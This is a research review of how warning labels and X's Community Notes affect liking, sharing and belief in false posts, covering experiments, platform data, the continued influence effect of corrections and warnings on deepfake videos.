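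This result is more persuasive than Lim and Perrault's because the control group liked 15.1% of false news posts, which left plenty of room for liking to change. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested sharing and liking separately, but their published figures allow a rough comparison. The two effects differ by 2.0 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.7 if the estimates are independent. They may not be, since they come from the same people, but the evidence still points towards a real difference.

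The researchers' explanation is that people consider accuracy when they decide whether to spread news, while a like is more about feeling or agreement. The control group's choices fit this. Adding up the published differences between types of post gives these rates:

| Type of post | Shared | Liked |
|---|---|---|
| False news | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| True news | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| Political social posts | 16.1% | 29.1% |
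| Non-political social posts | 12.6% | 42.4% |

Participants shared news the most and liked non-political social posts the most. The high sharing rate for false news may not be typical, because it depended partly on a few popular headlines. When Bhardwaj and colleagues left out the two most-shared headlines, the difference in sharing between false and true news was no longer significant.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest that some people who would normally have shared a true post liked it instead because they had both buttons. The same could happen with labels. Suppose a label stops 20 people from liking a false post but leads 20 others to like it instead of sharing it. The total number of likes stays the same even though the label has changed what 40 people do. To detect this, researchers would have to look at which actions each person combines or swaps, as well as the totals.

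The experiment shows that an intervention can change sharing without changing liking, but not that warning labels do so, because it tested an accuracy prompt. A reminder leaves the judgment to users, so someone who likes a post because they agree with it has no reason to think again. A label marks the post as false, which could spoil the agreement or amusement behind a like.

### Label experiments that measured both

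In the experiment most similar to Lim and Perrault's, labels significantly reduced liking but not sharing, the reverse of the popular claim. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK a simulated feed with 15 false and 15 legitimate posts about health, politics and money. For one group, a screen with the words "false information" covered nine of the false posts, and participants could click to see the post or to find out why it was covered. The researchers recorded which buttons people pressed.

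They reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an action are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 0.67 means the odds fell by a third. For rare actions, the rate itself also falls by about a third.

The labels lowered the odds of liking or loving a false post to 0.67 times those in the control group (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.84). The odds ratio for sharing was similar, at 0.63, but its confidence interval was wider, from 0.36 to 1.13, and the result was not significant (p = .12). This difference in significance is not enough to show that labels reduce liking but not sharing.

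The estimates suggest that the labels affected liking and sharing about equally. Participants shared only 1.9% of false posts, and 84% of participants shared none, so the estimate for sharing was much less precise than the one for liking. The interval for sharing contains the whole interval for liking. Lim and Perrault's counts also give an odds ratio of 0.66 for sharing, almost the same as in the British experiment. The two experiments' estimates for liking differ, but Lim and Perrault's is imprecise enough to be compatible with the British result.

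McPhedran and colleagues call the lack of a significant fall in sharing "particularly worrying", but acknowledge that sharing was probably too rare for a detailed analysis. Their estimates may also understate a label's effect on the post it covers, because they include the six false posts without a label. The labels did not measurably reduce liking or sharing of legitimate posts, so people had not simply become less active.

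Moravec and colleagues showed invented news headlines, styled as Facebook posts, to 398 American adults. For each headline, they asked separately how likely participants would be to read it, like it, write a supporting comment, write an opposing comment, and share it. Some headlines had no flag, and others had one of four designs: Facebook's original "Disputed" flag, a version with a stop sign, a version with the words "Declared Fake by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", and a version with both the stop sign and those words. After the first eight of the twelve headlines, participants read a short explanation of what the flag meant.

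After the explanation, the flag with the stop sign and the blunt wording reduced all five actions, including liking, even when the researchers controlled for how believable participants found the headline. Opposing comments fell along with supporting ones, so a strong label may lead people to leave a false post alone instead of arguing with it. That limits the post's reach but leaves fewer rebuttals for anyone who sees it.

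Moravec and colleagues expected the stop sign to affect liking, because people recognise it at once, and the wording to affect commenting, because people have to think about it. They found only partial support for this. The stop sign had a significant direct effect on liking only before the explanation, and the wording had one on supporting comments only after it. These patterns, like Lim and Perrault's, are weak evidence for the theory because finding one effect significant and another not doesn't establish that the two differ.

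Another weakness is that the explanation always came at the same point in the experiment, and participants may have grown more sceptical with time. In a follow-up with 84 people, the researchers assigned the explanation at random and found that it did make Facebook's original flag more effective at lowering belief. They tested no other flag and reported results only for belief, not for liking or sharing.

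Lazard and colleagues' experiment on false cancer cures supports the same conclusion, since willingness to like the posts fell by about as much as willingness to share them.

Other experiments recorded different kinds of engagement but combined them. Gruzd and colleagues compared a control group with one group that saw a "False Information" notice below each false post and another that saw the notice on a blurred screen covering the post. Participants in the control group reacted to or shared the five false posts 0.90 times on average, compared with 0.62 times with the notice below and 0.60 with the screen. Engagement was about a third lower with either label, and the extra click needed to remove the screen made no measurable difference. Because the researchers added shares and reactions together, the reduction could have come mostly from either.

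Jones, Diethei and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media*, used a more realistic setting. Their browser extension inserted false posts about COVID-19, some with Twitter's own warning, into people's real Twitter feeds. The extension recorded likes and retweets separately, but the main analysis added them up and called the total "sharing", so an effect on "sharing" may have come from likes rather than retweets. Separate results from this experiment and from Gruzd and colleagues' would be an easy way to test whether labels affect the two actions differently.

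The clearest sign of a larger effect on sharing than on liking comes from TikTok, which tested a warning on videos that fact-checkers had been unable to verify. TikTok (2021) reported that viewers shared these videos 24% less often and that likes fell by 7%. *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok*, by Irrational Labs, which helped design the warning, reports that the fall in shares was relative to a control group. Both companies had an interest in reporting a success, but the figures measure real users' actions and contradict the claim that warnings do not affect liking.

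Much of the gap between 24% and 7% could come from a prompt that appeared only when people tried to share. All viewers saw a banner on the video, but those who tried to share it were also reminded that the content was unverified and had to choose between cancelling and "share anyway". The reminder, or just the extra tap, may have deterred them, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that liking is harder to change. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) reports that likes on X fell almost as much as reposts after community notes appeared on posts, by 44.1% and 46.1%.

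## What happens to labelled posts on real platforms

On X, people like and repost a misleading post much less after a community note appears on it. But by then the post has usually received most of its likes and reposts, so the note reduces the totals only modestly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from X, because the company publishes its notes and their ratings, and researchers can work out when each note appeared.

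### How X chooses which notes to show

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found that X publicly showed only about 10% of the notes contributors wrote between October 2022 and June 2024.

A simple vote would favour whichever political side had more raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the alternative that they developed at Twitter. Raters mark a note as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and a program finds the values that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

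predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, without any information about their politics, so people who tend to rate notes alike get similar values. A note's score is the approval that remains after accounting for raters' leniency and viewpoints. X shows a note when its score reaches about 0.40.

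Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. One note gets 90 helpful ratings from people at +1 and 10 unhelpful ratings from people at −1. If the note's viewpoint is 0.5, the formula predicts every rating exactly (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0), so the note's score is 0 and X does not show it. A second note also has 90% approval, but from nine in ten people on each side. Viewpoint explains none of that approval, so the score is 0.4 and the note can appear. The real program also pulls all scores towards zero as a precaution, so in practice the second note would need slightly more support.

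Studies of X's notes cover only corrections that people with opposing views accept. A label on a more divisive post could have a smaller effect.

### Estimating what would have happened without a note

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated how posts with community notes would have done without them. They used synthetic control, a method that compares each noted post with a weighted mix of other posts built to resemble it.

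The researchers followed 40,078 posts on X between March and June 2023. Contributors had proposed notes for all of them, but X showed notes on only 6,757. For each of these, the researchers built a stand-in from a weighted mix of the other 33,321 posts. They chose weights that gave the mix nearly the same history of views, likes, reposts and replies up to the moment the note appeared. They also matched the author's follower count and the way the post had spread. They then compared the post with its stand-in over the next 48 hours.

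Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears. Two posts without notes had 800 and 1,200 reposts at the same age, an average of 1,000. Two days later, those two posts have 1,100 and 1,700 reposts, an average of 1,400, but the post with the note has only 1,200. The note seems to have prevented 200 reposts, which is half of the 400 expected after it appeared but only 14% of the 1,400 expected in total.

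The method works only if the post and its stand-in would have had similar engagement without the note. To test this, Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had arrived an hour earlier than it did. During that hour, the average gap between the two was only 0.3 reposts (confidence interval −0.8 to 1.4). A delay in X's system provided a second test. In 2023, X usually took about an hour to display a note after its score reached the threshold, and likes and reposts did not start to fall noticeably until that hour had passed. If the posts had been losing popularity for some other reason, the fall would probably have started before the note appeared.

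Posts without notes may still be less clearly misleading than posts with them, but the results changed little when the researchers used only posts whose proposed notes had scored highly, or when they also matched posts on their text.

### Likes fall nearly as much as reposts

The table gives the average results 48 hours after the note. The figures come from the corrected version of March 2026, in which Slaughter and colleagues fixed a software error that had altered the average effects by up to 8%. The last column is calculated from their results.

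| | Estimated total without note | Total with note | Change after the note | Change in total | Change per view after the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | −13.5% | −5.5% | |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | −44.1% | −13.3% | −35% |
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | −46.1% | −11.6% | −38% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | −21.9% | −6.9% | −10% |

Likes and reposts fell partly because fewer people saw the posts, but they also fell relative to views. For example, a post that would have gained 1,000 more views and 100 more likes without a note gains 865 more views and about 56 more likes with one. That is 65 likes per 1,000 views instead of 100, a fall of 35%. The same calculation gives a fall of 38% for reposts and 10% for replies.

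Liking drops nearly as much as reposting, even after allowing for the loss of views. This is much stronger evidence than Lim and Perrault's small experiment, because it comes from thousands of posts and from people using X as they normally would.

Notes reduce total likes and reposts much less than they reduce later ones because they arrive late. A note that prevents 44.1% of later likes prevents only 13.3% of all likes, which implies that about 70% of likes come before the note (1 − 13.3/44.1). For reposts, the share is about 75%. Because a larger share of likes than of reposts comes after the note, total likes fell slightly more than total reposts, even though the note had a slightly weaker effect on later likes.

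All the posts date from 2023, when X users could still see what other people had liked, so the results can't show whether notes deter private likes as strongly as public ones. Slaughter and colleagues also caution that people who stop liking and reposting may still agree with the post but be less willing to show that they do.

Replies probably fell less because many people reply to criticise a post, and a note gives them reasons to do so. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, cites evidence that anger in replies rises by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0% after a note appears, so some of the remaining replies are probably attacks on the post or its author.

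Notes seem to discourage reposting more among strangers than among the author's followers. Slaughter and colleagues reconstructed the chains through which posts spread from one user to the next, and found that among posts with similar numbers of reposts, those with notes spread through shorter chains. Direct followers may share the author's views or feel some loyalty, which would give them more reason to ignore the note than someone several reposts away.

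Notes reduced later reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1%, compared with 41.8% for left-leaning ones. Survey experiments might suggest the opposite, since Republicans tend to respond less to labels in them. However, this comparison is based on the political leaning of the posts rather than of the people who saw them, and the two groups of posts may differ in other ways.

Individual posts also vary widely around the averages. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that reposts rose after the note on 33% of posts, and views on 43%. Some of these increases are probably estimation errors, since a stand-in can't predict a single post exactly. But increases were more common among posts that had few reposts before the note, which suggests that notes sometimes draw attention to posts few people had noticed.

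### The cost of delay

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that a post with a note had received half of its first 36 hours' reposts after about six hours on average. The median note took 18 hours to appear. Slaughter and colleagues divided the noted posts into four equal groups by the speed of the note. The last column is calculated from their results:

| Time between post and note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
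|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

Across the first three groups, the note's reduction in later reposts falls only from about a half to about two-fifths. The reduction in total reposts shrinks much faster because there are fewer reposts left to prevent. The groups may differ in more than speed, so publishing a slow note sooner might not have the effect the table suggests.

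Very late notes can draw more attention to a post. In the group where notes took longest to appear, posts gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies after the note than comparison posts did, but later likes fell by 22.2%.

### Why one study found no effect

Two other teams also found large falls after notes appeared. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in noted posts with the change in similar posts without notes over the same period.

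*Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) compared 575 posts on X whose notes scored just above the threshold for being shown with 711 whose notes scored just below it. A note that scores 0.41 is probably much like one that scores 0.39, but X shows only the first. After a note appeared, retweets fell by 49.1%, replies by 32.4% and quote tweets by 34.6%. Total retweets fell by only 16% to 21% because many happened before the note appeared.

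Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues estimated a larger fall in reposts, 62.0% over roughly the first 12 hours after a note. Their data cover a longer period, and the effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first two months to 70.5% by the end of that period. Their estimates for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied range from 45.6% to 55.2%, close to the synthetic control result.

By contrast, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no detectable effect on retweets or likes. They analysed 30,267 tweets from July 2021 to April 2023. X made notes visible to all US users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December, so the researchers could compare tweets from before and after each step. But they had only each tweet's final number of retweets and likes, which combines engagement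 from before and after the note.

Any effect on those totals would have been small. If notes in the first months prevented 25% of later reposts, and only a quarter of reposts were still to come when a note appeared, the total would fall by about 6%. A difference of that size would be easy to miss, because final totals vary enormously between tweets and the tweets from before the roll-out were different from those after it. The roll-out study therefore doesn't contradict the others, since a note can halve the reposts that come after it while the programme as a whole has little visible effect on how far misleading posts spread.

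### Whether X's ranking explains the fall

According to X's guide to the programme, which Chuai, Tian and colleagues cite, notes do not affect how X displays a post. If this is accurate, X did not cause the fall in likes and reposts by showing noted posts to fewer people.

Ranking could still play an indirect part. If a note leads people to stop liking a post, a feed that favours posts with many likes may show it less. Fewer reposts also mean fewer people come across it. Slaughter and colleagues counted views from all feeds together, so they can't separate these causes.

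The loss of views is too small to explain most of the fall in likes and reposts. If notes had reduced the number of viewers without changing how they behaved, likes and reposts would each have fallen by about 13.5%, but they fell by more than three times as much. Replies fell by only 21.9%, so the loss of views could explain more than half of that drop.

The calculation assumes that the same kinds of people see a post before and after the note. If the note attracts critics who would never have liked the post, likes per view will fall even if nobody changes their mind. If the remaining viewers are mostly the author's loyal followers, the fall in likes per view will understate the note's effect.

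Twitter's own experiment, reported by Wojcik and colleagues, avoids most of this problem because the company randomly chose which users saw notes during their normal use of the site. Those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than users who didn't see the notes. The company measured likes and retweets per view, so a loss of views can't explain the result.

Those figures are close to the falls of 35% and 38% per view in the later data from X. Wojcik and colleagues think their estimate is too low, because delays in the company's data put some users in the wrong group. The data are not public, so outsiders can't check the result, but its agreement with independent research makes it more credible. The experiment also could not measure a note's full effect on a post's spread, because when one person decides not to repost, that person's followers may never see the post,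 whether or not they would have seen the note.

Together, the experiment and the per-view figures make it likely that most of the fall in likes and reposts comes from users' choices.

In a survey experiment on Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with a post's main claim but had no significant effect on whether they called the post accurate. The researchers suggest that some readers accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. This may be one reason many people continue to like posts with notes.

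### The 2020 election labels and the problem of selection

Twitter's labels during the 2020 US election seem at first to have had the opposite effect. Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, compared labelled and unlabelled tweets from the same accounts, using 115 accounts with at least three labelled tweets each. For each account, he calculated the average engagement on both kinds of tweet. The table shows the median account's figures:

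| | Tweets without labels | Tweets with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 3,834 | 10,304 |
| Retweets | 1,129 | 3,533 |
| Quote tweets | 123 | 351 |
| Replies | 236 | 494 |

Labelled tweets received more than twice as much engagement as unlabelled ones on every measure. Zannettou gives two reasons why this doesn't show that labels attracted engagement. Twitter gave priority to labelling tweets that were already spreading widely, so popularity probably led to labels. He also did not know when each label appeared, so the totals include likes and retweets from people who never saw one.

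Comparing tweets from the same account controls for the author's fame, but not for what the tweets say. A politician's claim of election fraud in November 2020 would probably have attracted more attention than the same politician's routine announcements, with or without a label.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues compared similar posts over time and found that community notes reduced later reposts by more than half. In their data, posts with notes had a median of 432 reposts in their first 36 hours, compared with 258 for posts without notes. This difference doesn't show that notes increase reposts, because popular posts attract more contributors and raters and are therefore more likely to get a note.

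High engagement with a labelled tweet does not always mean that users support it. Zannettou read 150 randomly chosen tweets that quoted a labelled tweet. Of these, 37 mocked the labelled tweet or its author, 19 corrected a false claim, and only 6 repeated or supported one. One user mocked Trump's tweet that he had won the election by quoting it and claiming to have won the Nobel Prize.

### What notes do to authors

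Some users delete a post after it receives a note. Renault and colleagues found that users deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display, compared with 8.6% of those whose notes scored just below it. Since little else separates the two groups, the note probably caused most of the difference. A deleted post can't collect more likes or reposts, so studies that follow only surviving posts understate the effect of notes.

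People whose posts are labelled don't seem to suffer a lasting loss of followers. In *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, Bobek and Pröllochs (2025) tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around the publication of 3,516 posts. They compared accounts whose posts had received a note with accounts whose posts had no visible note yet or never got one, and found no meaningful loss of followers. The data cover only the two weeks after each post. The study also left out accounts with 500 followers or fewer and those with more than ten notes, so the result may not apply to accounts that receive notes most often.

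People may follow an account because they share its politics or enjoy its posts, and one correction gives them little reason to unfollow it. A note is therefore a weak deterrent for authors who care mainly about audience size.

Community notes don't seem to make the people who receive them more careful about what they post afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, or before and after a comparable date if a note was proposed but never appeared. After a first note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%), which rules out any large average change. The researchers also used an AI model to judge which posts were misleading, and found no significant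 change in how many of those the accounts published.

The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand published 10.2% more posts after the note (confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). There is weaker evidence that they also published 8.3% more misleading posts. Defiance could explain this, but the researchers did not ask the account holders about their motives. The researchers tested 14 possible differences between accounts, and this one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. If the increase in misleading posts is real, it offsets some of the benefit of slowing the spread of the post that received the note.

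### Newer notes on X and Meta

The estimates of how notes affect likes and reposts on X use data from June 2024 or earlier, before AI systems wrote a large share of the notes. AI writers could draft notes sooner, which might make them much more useful. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes that appeared within 12 hours prevented about twice as large a share of total reposts as those that took 12 to 23 hours. But a note still can't appear until enough people with different views have rated it. People may also react differently to notes if they know that AI wrote them.

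Meta reported that by September 2026 its programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes in the United States, or about one note for every 28 contributors. Mündges argues that such numbers are of little use for judging effectiveness. They don't show whether people like or share a post less after seeing a note on it, or how much of its audience sees the post before the note appears. Meta could find out by hiding notes from a random group of users, as Twitter did in an experiment.

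The results from X are only a reasonable first guess for Meta's apps. Notes on X reduced later reposts by 46% to 51% on posts with images or video, compared with 38% on posts with only text, which is encouraging for Instagram, where most posts are photos or videos. However, Instagram users see and share posts differently from X users, and Meta's notes don't always correct a false claim.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that X's Community Notes missed the vast majority of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

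Notes have a small total effect because most fact-checked posts don't get one, and the notes that do appear come late. Indicator found notes on 20.5% of fact-checked posts on X and 3.0% on Instagram. If each note reduced a post's total reposts by 11.6%, and posts with and without notes were equally popular, notes would prevent about 2.4% of all reposts of fact-checked posts on X and about 0.3% on Instagram. The true figure for X may be somewhat higher, since popular posts are more likely to get notes.

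## Why false information keeps its influence after a warning

A user who doesn't like or share a labelled post may still be influenced by it. A false claim can go on shaping people's reasoning after a correction, which is called the continued influence effect. The effect appears within minutes, so forgetting can't be its only cause. But forgetting adds to it, because much of a correction's benefit disappears within about two weeks.

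### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave students at the University of Michigan a series of short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse, adapted from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. According to the early messages, the fire probably began with a short circuit in a closet, which had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Some students then read a correction from the police investigator, who said the closet had been empty before the fire.

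The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on another task and then answered questions. Some questions were about facts in the messages, while others required an inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The researchers counted the answers that fitted the story of carelessly stored paint and gas.

The second of their two experiments had 81 students in four groups:

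| What the students read | Inferences that fitted the paint-and-gas story | Direct references to paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then the correction and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson, with no mention of paint or gas | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95.2% of the students in that group remembered it. The last group's score of 2.10 is the baseline, and it is above zero because answers that blamed carelessness also counted. Without a correction, students made 2.22 more inferences than the baseline. The correction alone removed 8% of that excess, while the correction with evidence of arson removed 77%. Even with that evidence, students referred directly to the paint and gas about as often as before. Some of these references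 may be memories of the messages rather than beliefs about the fire, because the count included the recall test.

A direct question can miss this influence. In the first experiment, only 13.1% of the 61 students named the paint and gas when asked what was responsible for the fire, but 64.5% referred to them at least once without adding that the report was wrong. Both figures include students who never saw a correction. In most experiments on warning labels, researchers ask directly whether a headline is accurate, so they may overestimate how completely a label removes a claim's influence. However, a student who suggests gas cylinders as something that "could have" caused an explosion may only be guessing.

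Later experiments have usually found that corrections do more than this. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (2022) describes the typical result, in which a correction reduces people's reliance on a false claim, but often not to the level of people who never saw the claim.

### Why a correction can fail

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. If the closet was empty, nothing explains the explosions and oily smoke, and people may prefer a discredited explanation to none. If so, a false claim should be hardest to dislodge when it explains something important, and a correction should work better when it supplies another cause.

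Johnson and Seifert's results fit both predictions. Evidence of arson greatly reduced inferences about paint and gas. In the first experiment, some students read instead that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold, they made an average of only 1.13 inferences about such materials, compared with 3.40 among students who read about the closet and then the correction. Students used the paint and gas mainly when these could explain the fire, not simply because they had them in mind.

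Another possibility is that a reader builds an understanding of the event around the false claim and, when the correction arrives, doesn't revise everything that depended on the claim. If so, an immediate correction should work better than a late one, because the reader has drawn fewer conclusions to revise, and a warning before the claim should work best. But in a fuller 1994 report of their research, Johnson and Seifert found that students who received an immediate correction made as many inferences from the false claim as those who received it later.

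People may also fail to recall the correction when they need it. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind, but not the message that there weren't any. If this explanation is right, the effect should grow as the correction fades from memory, and reminders should reduce it. The effect can also occur in people who remember the correction when asked about it, because they may not think of it unprompted.

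Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, compared the last two explanations using online versions of the warehouse task. One group first read about paint and gas in the correction itself, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty, so these participants had no earlier belief to update. They still referred to the paint and gas about as often as people who had read the claim first and the correction later. This happened both in an experiment with written answers (157 participants) and in one where people divided points among possible causes (166 participants).

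Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that people search their memory for possible causes and recall the paint and gas without the context that ruled them out. Their result is evidence against incomplete updating, but it doesn't exclude the possibility that people were filling a gap in the story. Before the correction, participants had read about unexplained explosions, and the correction itself mentioned a possible cause.

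### How much corrections achieve

Researchers have combined many such experiments and often report the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference of 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) standard deviations.

*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), a review of 65 studies, found that corrections had an average effect on belief of .35, or about 0.75 standard deviations. The average was .48 (1.09 standard deviations) for claims that researchers had invented, but only .14 (0.28) for false claims already in circulation. The effect was also smaller for politics (.15) than for health (.27). The lower figures are the better guide to labels on social media, where users may have seen a claim many times before they see a warning.

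*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and estimated the influence that remains after a correction at .05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. This effect is small and only just statistically significant (p = .045). In these studies, corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had read it several times, or when the correction came after a delay. They worked better when they came from the source of the false claim.

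Corrections can look useless when the amount they reduce belief is confused with the amount of belief that remains. A 2023 review by Chan and Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The corrected estimate was 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average combined two different effects. The review had counted the fall in belief after a correction as positive and the belief that remained as negative.

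Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the diet worked. In a reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined figure as a measure of whether corrections defeat a false claim rather than just weaken it. They also noted that only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. But they agreed that corrections reduce belief, by 0.39 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50).

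Simmons's own analysis of the same data also puts the remaining influence at 0.39, so correcting a false scientific claim seems to remove roughly half of its influence. He warns against relying on either average because the studies differ so much. Still, in all these reviews, corrections reduce the influence of false claims but usually leave some of it.

### Explanations, warnings and timing

Platforms could improve a label by explaining what really happened. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) reviews evidence that corrections with an explanation work better than simply stating that a claim is false, and that detailed explanations work better than single sentences. For example, a "False" label on a photo of a flooded airport leaves the viewer wondering what the photo shows. A note saying that it shows a different airport ten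 years earlier would answer that question.

Telling people about the continued influence effect in advance also helps. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, gave participants a detailed explanation of the effect before they read anything. Participants then relied less on the false information, but still relied on it to some extent. Few social media users would read such an explanation before opening their feed.

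Most labels appear together with a post, but this may not be the best time. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,683 people saw 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it with the headline, and others saw it just after rating the headline's accuracy. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

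Tags shown after headlines reduced the number of headlines people misjudged a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside them. Tags shown before the headlines had no consistent benefit. Errors rose by 6.6% in one experiment and fell by 5.7% in the other.

Brashier and colleagues conclude that people store both the false claim and the correction, and that the correction fades. If the cause were instead a failure to update beliefs, tags shown before the claim should have worked best, because those readers had nothing to update, but they did not. A tag shown after a reader has made a judgment acts as feedback, which people remember better.

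The advantage of showing tags after a headline rather than with it may not apply to platforms, because it was clearer for true headlines and platforms rarely mark posts as true. For false headlines, tags shown afterwards lowered the average accuracy rating by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.08 for tags shown with the headline, a difference that could be due to chance. Social media users also scroll past many posts without judging their accuracy, so a later label would often have no judgment to correct.

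### How the benefit fades

Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, followed people for two weeks to see whether the effects of warnings on political headlines last. Participants rated 15 headlines from 1 (completely false) to 5 (completely true). The researchers had invented three of them, one suiting Democrats, one suiting Republicans and one neutral. Each false headline had a warning that either covered it until the participant clicked, appeared below it, or came after the participant had rated it. Of the 541 people who took the first survey, 418 also completed the second.

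One group rated the headlines before seeing any warning, so its first ratings show what people believed without one. Compared with that group, people who saw the warning before rating gave false headlines 1.28 points less if they suited their own party and 0.73 points less if they suited the other party. The warnings therefore also reduced political bias. Without a warning, participants rated false headlines that suited their own party 0.63 points higher than those that suited the other party. This gap was 0.22 points with a label below the headline and 0.08 points with a warning in front of it, and neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant.

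Two weeks later, participants saw the headlines again without warnings. The political gap had returned, at about 0.50 points, regardless of which warning they had seen. On average, participants judged 1.36 of the three false headlines to be true, although the researchers had told everyone at the end of the first survey which ones were false.

Grady and colleagues relate this to the sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but no longer connect it with their reason for rejecting it. Without that connection, a headline that suits their politics seems plausible again.

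By the second survey, all three groups had seen a warning, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. The groups' similar ratings could mean that all the warnings had worn off or that they had all kept some effect. Brashier and colleagues had a control group throughout, and their results favour the second possibility, at least after one week.

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) also found, in two experiments with 6,983 participants, that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately but that most of the effect was gone within two weeks. Simple reminders about accuracy made the effect last longer, which is what we would expect if people are failing to recall the correction.

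The fading of a warning's effect matters most when people see the claim again without its label, for example in a reworded post that Meta's software hasn't matched to the labelled one.

### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

Forgetting is unlikely to explain the results of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake, an AI-made video of someone appearing to say things they never said, and asked about it straight afterwards. Some participants had first read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", along with a short explanation of the term.

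The first two experiments used a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Participants rated whether he was guilty of a crime from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession.

In the first experiment, with 175 participants, people who watched the deepfake after the warning rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Fifty-three percent of them judged Carter guilty and cited the video's content as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group.

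The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a genuine recording of the same confession by an actor. It also added groups that saw no warning or only a general warning that deepfakes exist:

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 47.1% |
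| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Genuine | General | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Genuine | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession inaudible | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the deepfake was about as damaging as the genuine recording, raising the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning reduced this effect by 1.52 points, or 63%, so more than a third of it remained. The general warning lowered guilt ratings by nearly as much, although it did not measurably increase suspicion that this particular video was fake.

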